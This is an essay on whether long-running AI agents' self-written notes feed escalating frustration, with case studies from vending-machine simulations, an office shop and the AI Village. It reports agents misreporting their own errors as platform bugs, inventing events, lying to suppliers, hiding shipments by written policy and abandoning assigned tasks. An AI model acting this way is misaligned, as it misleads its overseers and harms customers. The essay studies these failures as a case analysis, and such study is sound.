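# Escalating distress and grievance in AI agents that reread their own notes

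## How agents keep notes and what rumination would mean for them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Some agents now run for weeks or months. No model can read that much history at once, so these agents write notes for themselves and work from those. In several long experiments, the agents' messages and notes grew more frustrated, despairing, self-critical or aggrieved as the run went on. The notes may contribute to this trend, because an agent that rereads its own complaint may then complain more. The subject here is expressed mood, meaning emotional language in an agent's output, and not whether the agent feels anything.

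In one case from July 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was competing with other agents to sell merchandise in the AI Village, an experiment in which the charity AI Digest gives a group of agents their own computers and a shared chat. On 9 July it published an article on the website Telegraph titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) reproduces the opening, in which the agent blamed "a fundamentally broken environment". Gemini later wrote its own account, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, to which the human editors added corrections. They noted that most of the "bugs" were Gemini's own misclicks and wrongly filled fields, though its terminal did have a real fault at one point. Gemini had also emailed their help desk and ignored the reply.

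So broken tools can explain only part of the plea. Gemini wrote the article thirteen days into the competition and, like every agent in the Village, worked from notes about earlier events. Did those notes turn a run of misclicks into the belief that it was trapped, or would Gemini have written the same thing without them?

### The loop and the context window

A language model on its own retains nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it, called the scaffold, has to supply everything it needs each time. Binksmith describes the cycle in *How the AI Village works*. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that explains its situation and lists its tools. The model replies in a fixed format that names one tool, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to the group chat. The scaffold carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and includes it in the next prompt.

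Each prompt also contains the transcript, a running record of recent messages and actions that grows with every turn. The context window, the text a model can read at one time, has a fixed size. After some hours of work the transcript would fill it, so the scaffold has to drop or shorten something. Stored notes are text that the agent writes for itself and that remains after this clearing. A session is the stretch of work between two clearings.

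### Three ways to keep notes

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. At each step, the model reads the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, filled that window after 51 simulated days on average, and from then on the oldest messages dropped out as new ones arrived. The agent could save text to a scratchpad, to a store that files entries under labels, or to a database that finds entries by similarity of meaning, but it did not have to read what it had saved. Sonnet wrote a long summary every simulated day, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never retrieved any of these summaries.

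If that holds for every Sonnet run, then stored notes cannot have carried trouble forward in the runs that broke down. The transcript still could have, because the agent's recent messages, including the text of the summaries it had just saved, stayed in view until the window moved past them. An agent can reread its own words without opening its notes, so any argument about notes has to distinguish between the two routes. A full window does not seem to cause these breakdowns either. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the window filled was only 0.167, though this is limited data, with each model's figures averaged over just five runs.

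In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic gave the agent a notes tool because the full history of the shop would have overwhelmed the context window. The agent could record information such as balances and projected cash flow and check it later. At one point, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

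In the AI Village, an agent has no choice about rereading its memory, because the scaffold includes it in every prompt along with the latest events. Binksmith describes how the memory is built, through a procedure the staff call consolidation. Every 40 actions (a click or a chat message counts as one), the scaffold prompts the agent to use its "consolidate" tool, which returns a prompt for a note of everything the agent wants to remember from its current context. The scaffold appends this note to the existing memory and starts a new session. Once the memory passes a certain length, the scaffold prompts the agent to rewrite it in a shorter form. The staff encourage agents to keep as much as they can and require that the rewrite not be absurdly short, because an agent that discards too much can lose track of its own work. The memory continues indefinitely, even when the agent gets a new goal,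 usually on a Monday.

The agents have little space for memory, but they consolidate it many times. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that the agents spent a day in May 2026 studying their own memory and found a limit of 7,500 characters, or about 1,200 English words. The limit applies only when an agent has to shorten its memory, and ordinary consolidation can exceed it. A November 2026 copy of AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page lists 358,414 computer actions by that agent. If it was prompted to consolidate every 40 actions throughout, that would come to about 9,000 consolidations.

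That page also shows the agent's memory at the time. After some lines on identity, collaborators and the current goal, Gemini describes its recent history as "a story of transformation forged in public failure" and lists four failed merge requests (proposed changes to shared code) by number. Gemini saw that sentence at the start of every new session until the next rewrite. One day's copy cannot show a trend, but it does show that emotional framing gets into the notes alongside the facts.

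A Village agent can also learn about its past from sources other than its stored notes. It can ask a search tool about a range of dates, and another AI reads the full chat from that period and writes the answer. Other agents remind it of things, and it can see its earlier work in its own projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Wiping an agent's notes would therefore leave these other records of its history in place.

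### The loop in notation

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of memory systems, puts the whole arrangement into two lines:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is in practice the language model, with trained weights $\theta$. It picks the action based on the new input $x_t$ (such as a message, a screenshot or tool output), what the reading operation $R$ retrieves from the memory $M_t$, and the current goal $g_t$. The writing operation $U$ then produces the next memory, $M_{t+1}$, from the old memory, the input, the action, the environment's feedback $o_t$ and any reward-like signal $r_t$.

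If $M$ stands for the stored notes alone, the designs differ in how agents read the notes ($R$) and update them ($U$). In Vending-Bench, Sonnet kept writing to its scratchpad but read nothing back. In the Village, agents get their memory back at every step but update it only after about 40 actions, when they either add an entry or rewrite all of it.

The two lines describe a loop, since actions shape the memory and the memory shapes later actions. Du concludes that one bad write can "pollute the store for many steps downstream". A complaint that misdescribes a misclick as a system failure would be such a write. The equations allow a spiral but don't imply one, since they apply equally to an agent that writes down a fix, reads it the next day and has less to complain about.

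Compressing notes could also weaken or strengthen a grievance. Du uses the term "summarization drift" for the loss of rare details through repeated summaries, and supports it with a worked example rather than a measurement. A rewrite might drop a grievance altogether. It might also keep the verdict that the computer is broken but drop the misclicks behind it, and the next session would then start from that verdict with no evidence to check it against.

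### Rumination

The term "rumination" for this circular dwelling on one's troubles comes from clinical psychology, chiefly from the work of the American psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema. *Thinking About Rumination* (Lyubomirsky, Layous and colleagues, 2015) summarizes her theory that people ruminate when they respond to distress by focusing repetitively and passively on the meaning, causes and consequences of their symptoms without working toward a solution. Repetition and passivity define rumination, rather than the negative thoughts that come up during it. In her experiments, people in a low or ordinary mood spent eight minutes either on prompts about themselves ("Think about what your feelings might mean") or on neutral scenes, such as a boat slowly crossing the Atlantic. People in a low mood who had focused on themselves then thought more negatively and solved problems less well than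 those who had distracted themselves, and than people who had not been low to begin with. Later work separated brooding ("Why can't I handle things better?") from pondering, which includes writing down one's feelings and analysing them in order to solve a problem. Brooding was associated with depression in both the short and the long term, pondering only in the short term. The theory has needed some revision, as Nolen-Hoeksema, Wisco and Lyubomirsky (2008) concede in *Rethinking Rumination*, because rumination predicts the onset of depression more consistently than its duration.

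Several of these elements could have a counterpart in an agent, and anyone with its logs could check. The agent may write about the same obstacle in entry after entry. Passivity is visible when it restates a problem and tries nothing new. Brooding corresponds roughly to an entry that laments the state of the system, and pondering to one that records which click failed and what to try next.

The closest parallel concerns memory. Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998) ran four studies on rumination in a depressed mood and found that ruminating subjects recalled more negative events from their own lives. An agent with a searchable store could show the same bias in $R$, through what it chooses to look up. In the Village, the scaffold supplies the memory automatically, so a bias would have to enter either through the history search or through $U$, when the agent decides what to write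 down and what to keep.

Other parts of the theory do not transfer to agents. Nolen-Hoeksema's theory starts from a depressed mood that a person feels, whereas an agent's log contains only words. People also return to their troubles unprompted, but a Village agent rereads its notes because the scaffold supplies them, so the rereading is not evidence that the agent tends to dwell on things. Nolen-Hoeksema came to regard rumination as a mental habit that forms when low mood and repetitive thought keep occurring together. A model's weights do not change while it runs as an agent in these experiments, so any habit-like pattern it acquires during a run must be stored in text that it rereads.

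In the experiments on people, dwelling harmed only those who were already low. By analogy, rereading might matter only when an agent's notes already contain something negative, but this is a guess that only tests on agents can settle.

### What a claim of amplification must show

Anyone who claims that stored notes amplify an agent's expressed mood has three things to establish: carry-over, growth, and dependence on the notes.

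Carry-over means that a mood or grievance expressed in one session reappears in the next. This is the easiest part to check, since it requires only comparing what the agent wrote before and after a fresh start. But it is weak evidence of rumination, because an agent whose printer is still broken ought to mention it again.

Growth means that the mood intensifies from session to session by more than new events explain. Suppose a reader scores each session for frustration from 0 to 10, and a session with a broken tool scores 4. If nothing goes wrong in the next session, a score of 0 would mean that no frustration carried over, and a score of 2 would mean that some carried over but was fading. Only a score above 4 would be growth. If a new tool breaks in every session, rising scores may reflect only the growing number of failures. Researchers can look for carry-over and growth in existing records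 such as AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which contains thousands of hours of agent activity.

An agent's mood depends on its notes if changing only the notes changes the mood. Logs of ordinary runs cannot establish this, because the notes, the model and the troublesome surroundings all persist together, so an experimenter has to intervene. The experimenter can remove the notes and see whether the escalation stops (an ablation), or give one agent another's notes and see whether the recipient starts behaving like the donor (a memory transplant). AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a looser trial from 2026, in which other agents talked Gemini out of its belief in a hidden adversary. A week later the correction was still in Gemini's memory and its mood had improved, but no uncorrected copy of Gemini ran alongside for comparison.

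There are four possible explanations for the recorded cases, and more than one may apply to the same agent. The stored notes may drive the escalation, because each session starts from the last one's complaints and adds to them. Training may make a given model slide into despair or self-reproach whenever a task goes badly, with or without notes. An agent's distress may also escalate because faulty tools, unreachable goals, other agents and human pranksters keep giving it new things to complain about. Or there may be less escalation than there appears to be, because people pick the most dramatic passages out of thousands of hours of logs and read a story into them.

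## Escalation in shopkeeping agents

The evaluation company Andon Labs tests whether an agent can stay coherent over months by having it keep a vending machine stocked, because the work is simple and never ends. Its founders, Backlund and Petersson, published the test, Vending-Bench, in February 2025. In the published logs, one agent reports its own daily fee to the FBI, another threatens a supplier with "total legal destruction" and a third begs for something to do. All three models are long out of date, but their logs are still relevant here because the same kind of mistake about a delivery set off all three breakdowns, and because Andon Labs also collected some figures on memory.

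### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. If it fails to pay for ten days in a row, the run ends. To sell anything, it has to search the web for wholesalers and email them, and another model, GPT-4o, writes their replies using real information about each company. Goods arrive in a storage room a few days after an order, and the agent gets an email when they do. The agent cannot handle the machine directly, so it gives instructions to a sub-agent, a second AI that stands in for a human worker and can move stock, set prices and collect cash. What customers buy is calculated from price, weather and the day of the week. Each tool call moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

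Backlund and Petersson gave each model five runs. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages and took five to ten hours of real time. One person with no prior knowledge of the task did the same job for five hours through a chat interface and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218, but it sold nothing in its worst run, and every other model also had runs that went badly wrong.

The agent's scratchpad and its two searchable stores have no size limit. The human participant used the scratchpad for suppliers' addresses and account numbers, while Sonnet used it more like a diary.

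### One late delivery, three breakdowns

Most of the failures in the paper began the same way. A supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected arrival date. First thing in the morning on that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to restock the machine. But deliveries could come later in the day, so the sub-agent found nothing in storage and returned errors. The agents then looked for an explanation, where a person would probably have waited for the arrival email or checked again in the afternoon.

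Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent had misread the rules and believed that the run would end after ten days without sales. At message 190 it searched the web for emergency contacts at the vending machine company, and three messages later it wrote to an "Executive Team" about a system failure that threatened "immediate business collapse". At message 245 it gave formal notice that it was closing the business, but the simulation kept charging $2 a day. Sonnet had declared the business closed, so it saw no legitimate reason for the fee. It complained of unauthorized charges at message 311 and reported an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI at message 359.

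Sonnet then stopped working on the task. When a model replies without using a tool, the scaffold sends a fixed line telling it to continue its mission. At message 391, Sonnet answered that it could not, because the business was dead and the FBI now held its assets. Twenty messages later, its reply was written as an entry in a federal crime database, listing $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack". The $476 would have paid the fee for another 238 days. Its next printed reply was written as a notice from the laws of physics, declaring the business "metaphysically impossible". At message 471 it wrote only a stage direction describing its own silence, and the last message of the run, number 1,076, is blank.

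Up to the letter to the FBI, Sonnet was still reacting to events, such as a failed restocking or another $2 charge. In the messages that the paper prints from the final stretch, Sonnet receives only the same automated line, but its replies go from a refusal to a criminal notice to a decree of the universe. This comes close to escalation beyond what new events explain, although it happened within one transcript and the repeated instruction is itself a kind of pressure. The escalation also didn't last, since the replies stopped.

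Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, checked its inventory once, before the goods had come, and concluded that the supplier, named in the log as Adrian Everett, had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods arrived later, but Haiku had stopped checking. It emailed Everett every day, gradually shortening its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second. In the one-second email, Haiku demanded a refund of $272.50, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of the business, a total of $30,926.50. It then told its sub-agent to prepare a "thermonuclear" filing for the small claims court. Late in the run, the claim was $54,520.50 and covered 124 days.

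In the 47 days between the two claims, the fees came to $94, but the claim rose by $23,594. Everett's replies, which Haiku called evasive and the paper does not print, may have provoked some of the increase, but they could hardly have caused $23,500 in new damage.

Two of the printed messages give the same 77 days and the same total, though they are at least 140 messages apart in a run in which Haiku wrote to Everett daily. (The exact gap is uncertain because the paper numbers the one-second email 1,081 in one place and 1,460 in another.) Haiku was probably copying the figures from its own earlier text, which may be how the claim persisted. Backlund and Petersson do not report whether it found them in the transcript or in its scratchpad, which it used heavily.

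Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245, announcing that its business had failed. More than 700 messages later, still receiving the line about continuing its mission, it begged for anything to do, offered to search for cat videos and asked to be saved from "existential dread". In its next reply, it asked whether it was only a collection of algorithms in a "digital prison". By message 1,002 it was narrating its actions in the third person, as a story about a listless agent who sighs and reluctantly checks the inbox. The agent in the story reopened an email and this time noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to stock the machine, so the goods must have arrived since. Gemini asked the sub-agent to restock, and the machine began to sell again.

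Gemini recovered by rereading a dated email from the simulation rather than its own account of the failure. Its gloomy prose did not prevent this, and it even reached the inbox through its narration. How desperate an agent sounds is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it can still do its job.

Other models reacted less dramatically to the same problem. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini began typing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which had no effect, and it could not use a tool for about 1,300 messages. It sounded calm and repeatedly reported that it would move on to the next day. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. A late delivery may explain why these agents got into trouble, but it cannot explain why one wrote to the FBI and another stayed calm.

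### What the memory figures show

Backlund and Petersson gave every agent the memory tools, so Vending-Bench cannot show directly what the stored notes contributed. Three of its findings provide indirect evidence.

Sonnet never reopened its scratchpad, so stored notes are an unlikely cause of its letter to the FBI. The paper suggests that writing the entries may still have helped Sonnet reason, as working through a problem on paper does. It does not say whether Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash read their notes during the runs described above, so stored notes may have played a part in those runs.

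The second finding is that agents did worse when they could see more of their history. Andon Labs ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, five runs each. Agents dragged down by their own earlier complaints would produce this result, but so would models that simply work less well with longer inputs, which is Andon Labs' explanation. The test measured net worth and sales, and nobody scored the agents' language. Agents used the memory tools about equally at all three window sizes, so those with small windows did not compensate by taking more notes.

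The third is the correlation of 0.167 between the day on which sales stopped and the day on which the window filled. If a full window triggered the failures, models whose windows filled early should also have stopped selling early. The correlation is computed from these averages:

| Model | Day sales stopped | Day window filled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
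| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The low correlation of 0.167 depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. In the paper's results, Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst run have the same net worth and the same units sold, which suggests that these values come from only one run. So 0.167 is weak evidence that full windows are harmless. A correlation of 0.81 would not prove that they do harm either, because a model that writes little per simulated day takes more days to fill its window and would also take more days to reach a failure that tends to come after a certain number of messages.

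The timing is better evidence that a failure did not require a full window and did not immediately follow one. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled. Sales also declined in the runs with 10,000 tokens.

But the angry emails did not start when sales ended. Haiku's sales typically stopped around day 8, when its context window still held everything that had happened, while its ultimatums continued past day 124. The window must have filled long before then, and much of what remained in it would have been Haiku's own recent threats. The transcript is therefore a plausible source of the escalation in Haiku's run, but the role of stored notes is unknown.

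### The man in the blue blazer

Project Vend moved the experiment from a simulation to a real shop. The agent, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, sold snacks to Anthropic employees and added tungsten cubes after someone asked for one as a joke. Willison (2025) reproduces part of its instructions, in which it was "the owner of a vending machine" and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Employees of Andon Labs restocked the shelves. Customers wrote to Claudius over Slack, a workplace chat service, though it had been told it was using email.

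On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. According to Anthropic, when a real employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, Claudius became "quite irked" and threatened to find someone else to do the restocking. That night, it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. From then on, it seemed to be playing the part of a human.

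The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a package. Claudius became alarmed at the confusion about its identity and tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Then Claudius realized it was 1 April. Its notes now described a meeting with security that never happened, at which it learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to its baffled customers, stopped claiming to be human and went back to selling snacks.

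Up to this point, the episode resembles the Vending-Bench runs. Claudius started from a false belief about a routine matter, became annoyed when corrected, and was appealing to security within a day. The episode ended differently, because a false note blamed the previous day's behaviour on a prank and so gave Claudius a reason to drop it. A later session that read the note would have considered the matter closed.

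Anthropic says it does not know what set off the confusion or how Claudius recovered, and it warns against drawing broad conclusions from one example. Claudius noticed the date before the invented meeting appeared in its notes, so the entry may only have recorded a recovery that was already under way. Anthropic doesn't say whether earlier notes mentioned Sarah or the contract, so it is unclear whether the notes helped to start the episode. Still, the case shows that notes written during a crisis don't always prolong it. An accurate note that Claudius had spent a day believing it was human might have done more harm than the one about the invented meeting.

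### Whether newer models still break down

By the following summer, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in company offices, run by six different models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that many of them tend towards hyperbolic and grandiose language that "seemingly grows over time" as they interact with themselves and one another. In extreme cases the sense of urgency became so strong that the agents stopped using their tools efficiently.

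The main example is a Claude 4 Sonnet agent that acted as chief executive over two other agents. Customers were asking for refunds, which only the human staff could issue, and the staff did not respond for some time. The agent's reasoning filled with capital letters, skulls and a "nuclear payment apocalypse", and in one entry it complained of more than 30 minutes without a response. It also created many notes and tasks in the same style, which Andon Labs calls practically meaningless. Because the escalation had reached the stored notes, a later session that opened them would have found plenty of alarm but little information about what each customer was owed. However, the report does not show that the agent ever reread the notes, and it gives no week-by-week counts, so the claim that the escalation grew rests on the staff's impression of the logs.

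Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the second phase of the office shop. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, look up customers' past orders and set itself reminders, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic reports no second identity crisis, though staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and its chief executive had spent the night discussing "eternal transcendence", until firmer prompts largely ended this. Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, it is unclear which of them had caused the earlier problems.

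Andon Labs has since replaced its simulation with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which agents run the business for a full simulated year and deal with suppliers who try to cheat them, delayed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the table with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI. The best models use tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline in performance, whereas in the 2025 version tool use dropped noticeably in all models after about 120 days.

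The new version also gave agents proper tools for taking notes and setting reminders. If stored notes were enough to cause a breakdown, better notes should have made long runs worse, but the strongest models still got through the year. This is evidence against notes being a sufficient cause. The models had also changed a great deal in the meantime, so notes could still aggravate trouble in a model already prone to it. xAI's Grok 4.3 did much worse than the strongest models, finishing with an average of $35, less than a tenth of its starting money. Average earnings and tool use also don't show how an agent talked about its losses.

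Recent runs have drawn attention for dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes three new models that lied to suppliers about competing prices, two of which also refused refunds to customers. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes, as a policy, that it would hide duplicate shipments. Stored notes can evidently hold rules of conduct as well as facts, so an agent could presumably also save a policy of distrust towards a supplier. Andon Labs was looking for misconduct, however, so the lack of examples of despair in its post is weak evidence that there was none. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel* quotes a more general impression from Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, who said in February 2026 that models had gone from a "slightly dreamy, confused state" to a good grasp of their situation.

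Some researchers now measure breakdowns directly, by tracking agents' actions and ignoring their tone. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) detects "meltdown", a shift into incoherent looping, by calculating how varied an agent's recent tool calls are. *NetAgentBench* (2026), which has agents configure computer networks, checks for five warning signs, including the same command four times in a row and three destructive commands within any five. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest rate of these breakdowns, at 38.7%, so capable models were still getting stuck after bad feedback in 2026. An agent could trigger any of the five signs without writing anything unhappy, so the rate does not show how often the agents sounded distressed.

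The clearest recent examples of expressed grievance come from another Andon Labs business, four radio stations. In December 2025 the company gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI a station and $20 each, and told them to develop a radio personality and make a profit. In January, Claude Haiku 4.5 read the news of a fatal shooting by a US immigration officer and devoted its station to protest. Its use of the word "accountability" rose from 21 to 6,383 times a day, according to Bug's *Može li umjetna inteligencija samostalno voditi radio stanicu?*. It also took up labour rights, began to question its own working conditions and tried to quit.

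The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that Andon Labs tried to keep the station going with automated messages of encouragement. Claude treated these as orders from an authority and grew more defiant. Sonnet had reacted similarly in the 2025 simulation, when the scaffold repeatedly prompted it to continue its mission. In April, Andon Labs moved the station to Claude Opus 4.7, which has apparently been more stable.

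OpenAI's station stayed calm. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which began as the best presenter of the four, used the phrase "Stay in the manifest" in 99% of its broadcasts for 84 days in a row. When its attempts to buy music failed, it told listeners that corporations had imposed a "digital blockade", as Watson's *«Unerträglich»: Das passiert, wenn KI einen Radiosender übernimmt* reports.

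## Gemini's complaints in the AI Village

In the AI Village, another of Google's models has been complaining about its computer since 2025. AI Digest has run the Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. It started with four agents and has grown to more than 15. After the message that sets the goal, the staff send the agents only perhaps one to four messages a week.

Nearly all the agents run on the same scaffold, so if one model complains far more than the others, the scaffold alone is probably not the cause. Memory also carries over from one goal to the next, so a grievance can stay in an agent's prompt for months. But AI Digest runs no control group, such as a second Gemini without a memory, and Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the Village as "closer to a field site" than an experiment.

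Binksmith mentions that the staff give Gemini agents two extra instructions in their scaffold because these agents kept making the same mistakes. The agents must look up the coordinates of a button or box with a special tool before clicking on it, and they must never make two tool calls in one reply, such as clicking on a box and typing into it. If an agent sends both calls together and the click misses, the text goes somewhere else, and the agent finds out only afterwards. Much of what Gemini 2.5 Pro has called system failure began with a missed click.

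### The plea of July 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the Village on 24 April 2025. According to AI Digest's timeline, it spent two days in May locked out while the other agents planned a new project. In June, it accidentally tweeted its own password while asking for technical support, and Twitter suspended the account. It then spent three days in Firefox's source code trying to fix a problem with its interface. The merchandise contest began right after that, on 26 June, so its memory may already have contained a lot about these problems.

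Each agent had to open an online shop, and the most profitable shop would win. Viewers could still post in the group chat at first, and some falsely claimed that animal merchandise was booming. Gemini gave up its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, and drew a Japanese bear. Then it reported a series of faults. The "Publish" button at Printful, a company that prints shirts to order, did not respond. A drawing program called XPaint opened whenever Gemini tried to continue. Gemini lost access to its home folder, and then its terminal, browser and Gmail all seemed to stop working.

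Most of the bugs Gemini reported were its own misclicks and typing errors, which the staff noted in their corrections to *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. A click on the wrong icon would explain the XPaint problem, for instance. The one real fault was in the terminal scaffolding, the software that passes the agent's typed commands to its computer, and the staff do not say how long it lasted. Other agents also mistook their own errors for bugs. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* describes how Claude Opus 4 struggled with a "Create store" button for more than 75 minutes before a viewer pointed out that its store name was too long.

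Opus later published more than 25 marketing articles on Telegraph, which lets anyone post without verifying an email address. This may have given Gemini the idea for the article it posted on day 99 of the Village. Carrigan's *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs* quotes a longer extract, in which Gemini wrote that it was "completely isolated", could not create a product and could not contact the administrators. In fact, its shop had been open for about a week, and the help desk had already answered its email. It did have fewer people to turn to, because the staff had restricted the chat to agents during the contest.

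The next day, two members of staff stepped in. One of them, Zak, found that Gemini was not using the coordinates tool correctly and kept clicking on the wrong things. After a restart of its computer, Gemini got back to work. It uploaded the bear T-shirt with five days to spare, at about the time of this repair, and made four sales for a profit of $22. (The AI-written recap on the Village timeline has Gemini never listing a product, but the staff's notes contradict it.)

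Gemini included both explanations in the account it wrote after the contest. It called Zak's diagnosis humbling, but it also described two weeks of system failures, blamed further bugs for the lack of a last-minute rush, and suggested donating its profit to a project for browser stability. AI Digest's accounts of the contest quote Gemini's messages and article but not its memory, so it is unclear whether its notes had already described it as trapped before day 99.

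### Named failures

Over the following months, reporting bugs became one of the Village's main activities. The agents spent much of the last week of August 2025 documenting supposed platform bugs. The week after, they abandoned a debating tournament to report more, although Adam Binksmith, who directs the Village, repeatedly told them to get on with the debates. They then could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. The other 52% were not necessarily real, because an agent that repeats a wrong click gets the same wrong result. In October, Binksmith let the agents choose their own goals but, according to AI Digest, asked them to stop reporting their own mistakes as bugs.

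*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leading figure in this. Kozobarich and Horwitz, who wrote the essay, are regular viewers of the Village with no ties to AI Digest, and they call it far from rigorous. They recall a week when Gemini led the others in "documenting" 26 bugs. They do not date it, but it sounds like one of those two weeks.

Gemini also gave its problems names, such as Schrodinger's Repository, the Seven Layers of Validation Hell and the Paperclip-Labyrinth. Another was the "chat-to-calculator bug", in which Gemini saw a chat icon on its toolbar that was not there. When it clicked on the spot, the calculator opened. Gemini reported receiving messages through this imaginary chat, while using the real chat to tell the other agents that it could not reach them.

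Naming a problem saves space in a short memory, but the name leaves out the click that led to the problem. When Gemini reads about the "chat-to-calculator bug" in a later session, it has no reason to check whether the icon exists.

Gemini also changed its explanation for its problems. In the July plea it had blamed a broken machine, but now it wrote of "systemic hostility" and "adaptive security barriers", and complained that its environment was "uniquely and quantifiably more hostile" than those of the other agents. That is unlikely to have been true, given how similar the agents' scaffolds are. From 17 November 2025, the agents' goal was to start a blog. Gemini posted 17 times, twice under the title "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure". According to *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025), it was still posting on 27 November, when o3 and GPT-5 had published nothing for ten days.

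On day 252, 9 December, Gemini's memory changed sharply. Binksmith had told the agents that their problems were mainly user error, and Gemini stored this under the heading "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation". It wrote that the news had "fundamentally invalidated my entire operational framework" and that the failures it had named were "now understood as flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

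Kozobarich and Horwitz report that the persecution story also appeared throughout the Gemini agents' memories, but the one passage they attribute to Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory is this retraction. The best-documented entry from this period is therefore an accurate correction. A person who learned that they had been clicking in the wrong place might just note the right place, but Gemini described the collapse of a world view. Self-reproach had replaced the grievance in the entry and was about as intense.

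### Quitting the chess tournament

Six days later, the staff asked the agents to play chess against each other on the website Lichess. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* describes a week of wrong clicks and misread positions, which the agents again took for faults in the site. Some obstacles were real. GPT-5 never received its login emails and played no games. Claude Opus 4.5 failed for 28 sessions in a row to move a piece by clicking, then switched to sending its moves as typed commands, which worked at once. Nearly every other agent did the same within hours.

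On the last day, 19 December, Gemini wrote to the help desk about "game-breaking bugs". The staff replied that Gemini could just do its best with workarounds, as it was the last day. Gemini had ignored the help desk's answer in July, but this time it read the answer. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, it complained that the staff had brushed its report aside, which it called "deeply disappointing", and decided that its only sensible option was to withdraw.

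Gemini spent the rest of the day as the tournament's self-appointed historian. When Opus reported a final tally of 91 moves, Gemini told the chat that the figure was an "irrefutable monument to the platform's complete collapse", on the grounds that Opus had sent its moves by command. An agent that treats a rival's success as proof that the site has collapsed will struggle to find evidence against its theory. Only ten days earlier, Gemini had rejected the same kind of theory in its memory. If the day 252 entry was still there, it did not stop Gemini from blaming the site.

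Village viewers can read a version of each agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces before it acts. Gemini's visible thoughts did not quite match what it wrote in chat. Around this time, the Geminis' visible thoughts became breezy. The agents treated problems as simple misclicks and called tasks "easy peasy" there, while they continued to report bugs in their chat messages and memories. During one contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro congratulated the successful agents in chat but called two of them "smug bastards" in its visible thoughts.

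Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model now summarizes the Geminis' real reasoning and adds its own tone. They base this on what look like leaked instructions to the summarizer, and on thoughts that open with a reminder to play the part of Gemini. If they are right, "smug bastards" is not reliable evidence of Gemini's private opinion, and neither are the cheerful remarks about misclicks. The complaints in chat and memory are better evidence of what the agent itself produced, and they are also what other agents and later sessions read.

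### "I will wait"

Gemini's loops were less colourful but took up more of its time. When something blocked its work, it repeatedly announced that it would wait. According to AI Digest's page on the agent, which includes a history by Claude Sonnet 5.5 that may contain errors, Gemini sent hundreds of nearly identical messages. It sometimes noticed the repetition. In one message, it said it was in a loop and added, "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait."

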